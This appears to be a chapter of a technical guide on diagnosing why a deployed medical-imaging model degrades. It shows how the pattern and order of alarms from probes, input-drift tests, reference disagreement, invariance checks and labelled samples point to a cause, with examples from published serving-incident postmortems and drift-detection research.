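When a hospital labels a small random sample of slides and also runs several monitors that don't need labels, often only some of the alarms go off. Which alarms go off helps narrow down the cause, because a check can respond only to a change in something it depends on.

The results of fixed probes depend only on the served model, f, and the software around it. A comparison of live slides with a stored sample depends only on the inputs, if it uses the slides themselves and not f's outputs. Disagreement depends on f, the inputs and the reference model, g. The violation rate of an invariance rule depends on f, the inputs and the tool that makes the altered copies. The error rate on labelled slides depends on f, the inputs and the correct answers. So if disagreement rises while the probe results and the inputs stay the same, g has probably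 changed.

### Five causes and five checks

The table extends this reasoning to five causes. Entries marked "Tested" are responses measured in an experiment, and the others are inferences from how the checks work. Each experiment tested only one or a few entries, so the table as a whole is also an inference.

| Cause | Fixed probes | Live inputs against stored sample | Disagreement with g | Invariance violations | Small labelled sample |
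|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed served model | Alarm (tested) | Quiet | Alarm if answers to live slides change | May rise or fall (rise tested) | Alarm if accuracy falls (tested) |
| New inputs | Quiet | Alarm (tested) | Alarm if f and g react differently (tested) | Alarm if answers become less stable (tested) | Alarm if accuracy falls (tested) |
| New correct answers | Quiet | Quiet (tested) | Quiet | Quiet | Alarm (tested) |
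| Changed reference model | Quiet | Quiet | Alarm (tested for graders) | Quiet | Quiet |
| Broken invariance rule | Quiet | Alarm if new inputs broke the rule | Possible if new inputs broke the rule | Alarm if f correctly changes its answer | Alarm if f's answers are now wrong |

Probes can trigger an alarm when the model has not changed, because new hardware or a busier server also shifts the answers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine configuration alone can change coding benchmark scores by several percentage points. Probes can also miss a real change if it affects only a few servers or only inputs unlike the probes.

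If only the correct answers change, no check that works without labels will raise an alarm, for the reason given earlier. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which tracks how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions.

An invariance rule rarely breaks unless something else has changed. In the earlier examples, a moved camera changed the inputs, and a revised government policy changed the correct answers. If violations rise while the probes and inputs stay the same, the engineer should first suspect the tool that makes the altered copies.

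Real changes can also combine several causes. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) examined INSECTS, a benchmark with five documented changes linked to temperature. At all five, both the inputs and their relation to the correct answers changed.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. If two checks each detect 80% of the changes they should, and they miss changes independently, both would go off for only 64% of the changes that should trigger both. At least one alarm would be missing for the other 36%.

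### Probes change while the inputs look the same

Suppose f's answers to the probe set change on Monday, while the live slides still match the stored sample. The likely causes are a new model, new software or hardware around it, or chance. The engineer repeats the probes at the same hours she recorded the baseline. If the difference persists, she still doesn't know whether the change matters.

She can find out by running f again on 1,000 of last month's slides, for which she has the old answers on file. A pathologist then reads only the slides whose answers have changed. Suppose 40 have changed, and the old answer was right on 30 of them and the new one on 10. On these 1,000 slides, f's error rate has risen by 20/1,000, or two percentage points. The standard error is about 0.6 points, so labeling just 40 slides gives the hospital strong evidence of harm.

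The probes also have to take the same route as real requests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding product worse but did not affect the API, so probes sent to the API would have missed them. The company had lowered the product's default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The limit on length had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed that it caused a 3% drop.

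Some changes that probes could detect are harmless. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding assistant. A team tested possible causes one by one, including hardware, software versions, prompts and request encoding. It found that the text sent to the model contained two extra newline characters, and concluded that they did not affect performance. A method as sensitive as log probability tracking might well have raised an alarm over them. The team found no single large cause for the complaints, only smaller ones, such as slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

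### Three faults that degraded Claude

The faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure mentioned earlier show that even the company running a service can find it hard to recognise that the service has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the faults overlapped in August and September 2025.

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sent many more to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
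- On 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to tokens that should rarely appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed this for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

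Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it released changes to small groups first. The evaluations were noisy, and they missed the damage partly because Claude often still reaches a good final answer after an isolated wrong token. Unrelated conditions affected whether the compiler bug appeared, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms.

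Anthropic eventually learned of the problem from users' complaints. These began in early August, but at first the company could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

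Complaints can reveal failures that nobody designed a test for. But people seldom report good answers, so complaints are like labels from a biased sample and can't be used to estimate an error rate.

Outside probes would probably have missed the routing fault for weeks. A customer sending 15 short requests a day, as in the B3IT trial, would have sent 360 in the 24 days before 29 August. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, about three would have reached the wrong server, too few to stand out. At the peak rate of 16%, a day's 15 requests would have had a 93% chance of including at least one that was misrouted, but the peak lasted only an hour.

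Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release and promised better tools for tracing users' reports. The continuous evaluations address the routing fault most directly, because tests on a correctly configured server could not have found it. Anthropic has not published detection rates for any of these measures. The problems of spring 2026 arose instead in the product built on top of the model, and users again noticed them first.

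### Only the labelled sample goes off

In the opposite case, f makes more errors on labelled slides, but nothing else has changed. The most likely explanation is that the standard for the correct answer has changed. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for studying dataset shift, gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals replaced the SIRS criteria for sepsis with the SOFA criteria, so the same patient record can now have a different label.

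*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) tested this pattern on Covertype, a public dataset of forest types. Swapping two easily confused labels in a region containing 22% of the cases left every input monitor at zero, but a test that used the labels detected the swap at nine standard errors.

The test trains two classifiers to guess whether a case is old or new. One sees only the slide, and the other sees the slide and its diagnosis. Each has a loss, which is the average of −log(probability it gave to the right guess). The measure of changed answers is

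D = loss with the slide only − loss with the slide and diagnosis.

Suppose old and new slides look alike, there are equally many of each, and the correct diagnosis has changed for 22% of them. The slide-only classifier can do no better than 50%, so its loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693. For the affected 22%, the diagnosis reveals whether the case is old or new, so the other classifier's loss there is zero. Its average loss is 0.78 × 0.693 ≈ 0.541, and D ≈ 0.152. Dividing D by log 2 gives back the 22%. (This holds only if each slide has one definite correct label and the mix of slides has not changed.)

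If new slides look nothing like old ones, the slide-only classifier already tells them apart perfectly, so D is zero whether or not the standard has changed. In *What Changed?*, Oda therefore built a monitor with separate alarms for changed answers, changed inputs, and "incomparable" cases, where the inputs have changed too much to judge the answers.

In 40 runs on artificial data streams, this monitor had no false alarms, missed no changes, and always identified the type of change correctly. It took 500 to 1,650 observations to react. Oda's re-implementation of WATCH, which uses its two martingales to tell the types apart, needed only 34 to 51 observations to detect one abrupt change of rule but missed three of five weaker changes. With only 40 runs, the true error rate could still be about 9%, and the same person designed the method and the comparison. Late labels delayed the detection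 of changed answers by exactly as long as the labels took to arrive. A hospital that labels 20 slides a week would need 25 weeks to collect even 500 labels.

Before concluding that the standard has changed, the engineer should check whether the people who apply it have changed instead. She can ask the pathologist to read 200 old slides without seeing the original diagnoses. If repeat readings usually differ from the originals on 3% of slides but now differ on 12%, either the standard has changed, perhaps because of a newly published guideline, or the reader has, perhaps because the pathologist is newly hired. But small differences between readers may go unnoticed. In a set of photographs labelled by many people, Oda's test detected random errors in 10% of the labels but no difference between real groups of labellers, such as fast and slow ones.

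If the new readings match the old ones, the standard is probably unchanged and another check has missed something. For example, a weak stored-sample test could miss a new stain that makes tumours look healthy. Once enough labels are available, SGShift, a method from *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), can search for a small set of features that explain the change.

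### Which alarm goes off first

Sometimes every alarm eventually goes off, and only their order indicates the cause. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo et al., 2024) studied a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error from each image. One monitor tracked the images and another tracked these estimates. The researchers expected a worn camera to change mainly the images, and a new airport with a wider runway to change the estimates too.

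Each monitor trains a network to guess which of two samples is more recent. A right guess multiplies the monitor's capital by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. Without drift, the guess is right half the time, so the bet is fair. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 100, so the fastest possible alarm takes 13 right guesses in a row. Each monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so the chance that either of two monitors does is at most 2%.

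With noisy images, the alarm came after 14.9 steps on average, close to the minimum of 13. An earlier conformal martingale took 38.1. For the new airport, the averages were 21.7 and 62.8 steps. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials without drift. The aircraft would have left the runway after about 105 steps with the noisy camera and 85 at the new airport, so both alarms came in time.

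In a later experiment, Hindy and colleagues added a monitor for brightness and recorded when each of the three went off.

| Change | Image monitor | Estimate monitor | Brightness monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 15.5 steps | 26.2 steps | No alarm |
| New airport | 22.7 steps | 16.4 steps | No alarm |
| Darker images | 23.0 steps | 28.8 steps | 17.7 steps |

The image and estimate monitors both went off after every change, because noisy images also distort the estimates. The matching monitor always went off first for the noisy camera and the new airport, but only 89% of the time for darker images. In the other 11%, the image monitor went off first, and an engineer would have wrongly blamed a noisy camera. An engineer would also blame the wrong cause whenever the real one had no monitor of its own. The order also depends on how quickly each monitor learns, so it might not be the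 same in another system.

The diagnosis mattered for the repair. The table gives the squared error of the estimates after each response, compared with 0.17 before the change.

| Change | No action | Retrain on all data equally | Retrain mainly on recent data | Replace the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.225 | 0.759 |

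Replacing the camera was bound to work in the simulation because it restored the original images. Retraining on noisy images recovered only part of the loss, which is the more useful result.

### What may follow an alarm

The engineer needs the least evidence to justify collecting labels. An alarm that persists when she repeats the check is enough, unless a quick look at the slides already reveals the fault, such as black images. She should label a random sample to measure the harm, and add the disputed slides if she also wants to find the source of the harm.

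Returning to an earlier version of f requires evidence, from the probes or a record of releases, that f or its software has changed, and some sign that the old version was better. Because a return is quick and easy to undo, the evidence can be weaker than for retraining. For example, Anthropic withdrew its new token-selection code from Sonnet 4 out of caution, although its engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug there. A return also tests the diagnosis, because if the probe answers return to normal but the error rate stays high, the new version was not the main problem. A return does not help if the standard has changed, and a customer who rents a model can return to the old version only while the provider still offers it.

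Retraining is justified only when labels from current conditions show a higher error rate and the inputs and labels are sound enough to learn from. The measured error rate is a better guide than the type of drift. In one of Oda's artificial streams, only the inputs changed, and retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Labeling that many slides at five minutes each would take a pathologist 167 hours. The inputs also changed at the new airport, but retraining there removed most of the added error, because the aircraft model did not handle its new inputs well and Oda's model already did. In another of Oda's streams, the correct answers changed, and retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%.

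Some faults need a repair elsewhere. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map of cause and effect that covers the data pipeline, the model's servers, the application and the outside world. An engineer would follow an alarm back through the map to the team whose component changed. If a data job failed, the team would repair it, whereas a lasting change in the world may lead to retraining. The engineer may also conclude "cannot determine", which is realistic when two changes coincide. The proposal has no experimental evaluation yet. If the hospital can't find or fix the cause at one clinic, it can stop using f there. *dashi* also recommends this restriction when a model does not transfer well enough.

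Before replacing the reference, the engineer needs evidence that it is at fault and that f still works. For a reference model, she runs g on some stored slides and compares its outputs with the old ones. For a stored sample, she has to confirm with current labels that f's error rate has not risen. For an invariance rule, a pathologist has to confirm that the altered slides now have different correct answers.

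Retraining f also changes its probe answers, its disagreements with g and its violation rate, so the engineer has to record all three baselines again. Each restarted monitor adds a new risk of false alarms. Oda suggests dividing a lifetime limit on this risk among the restarts in shrinking shares, as in the earlier scheme for an endless series of tests, so an alarm needs stronger evidence after each restart.
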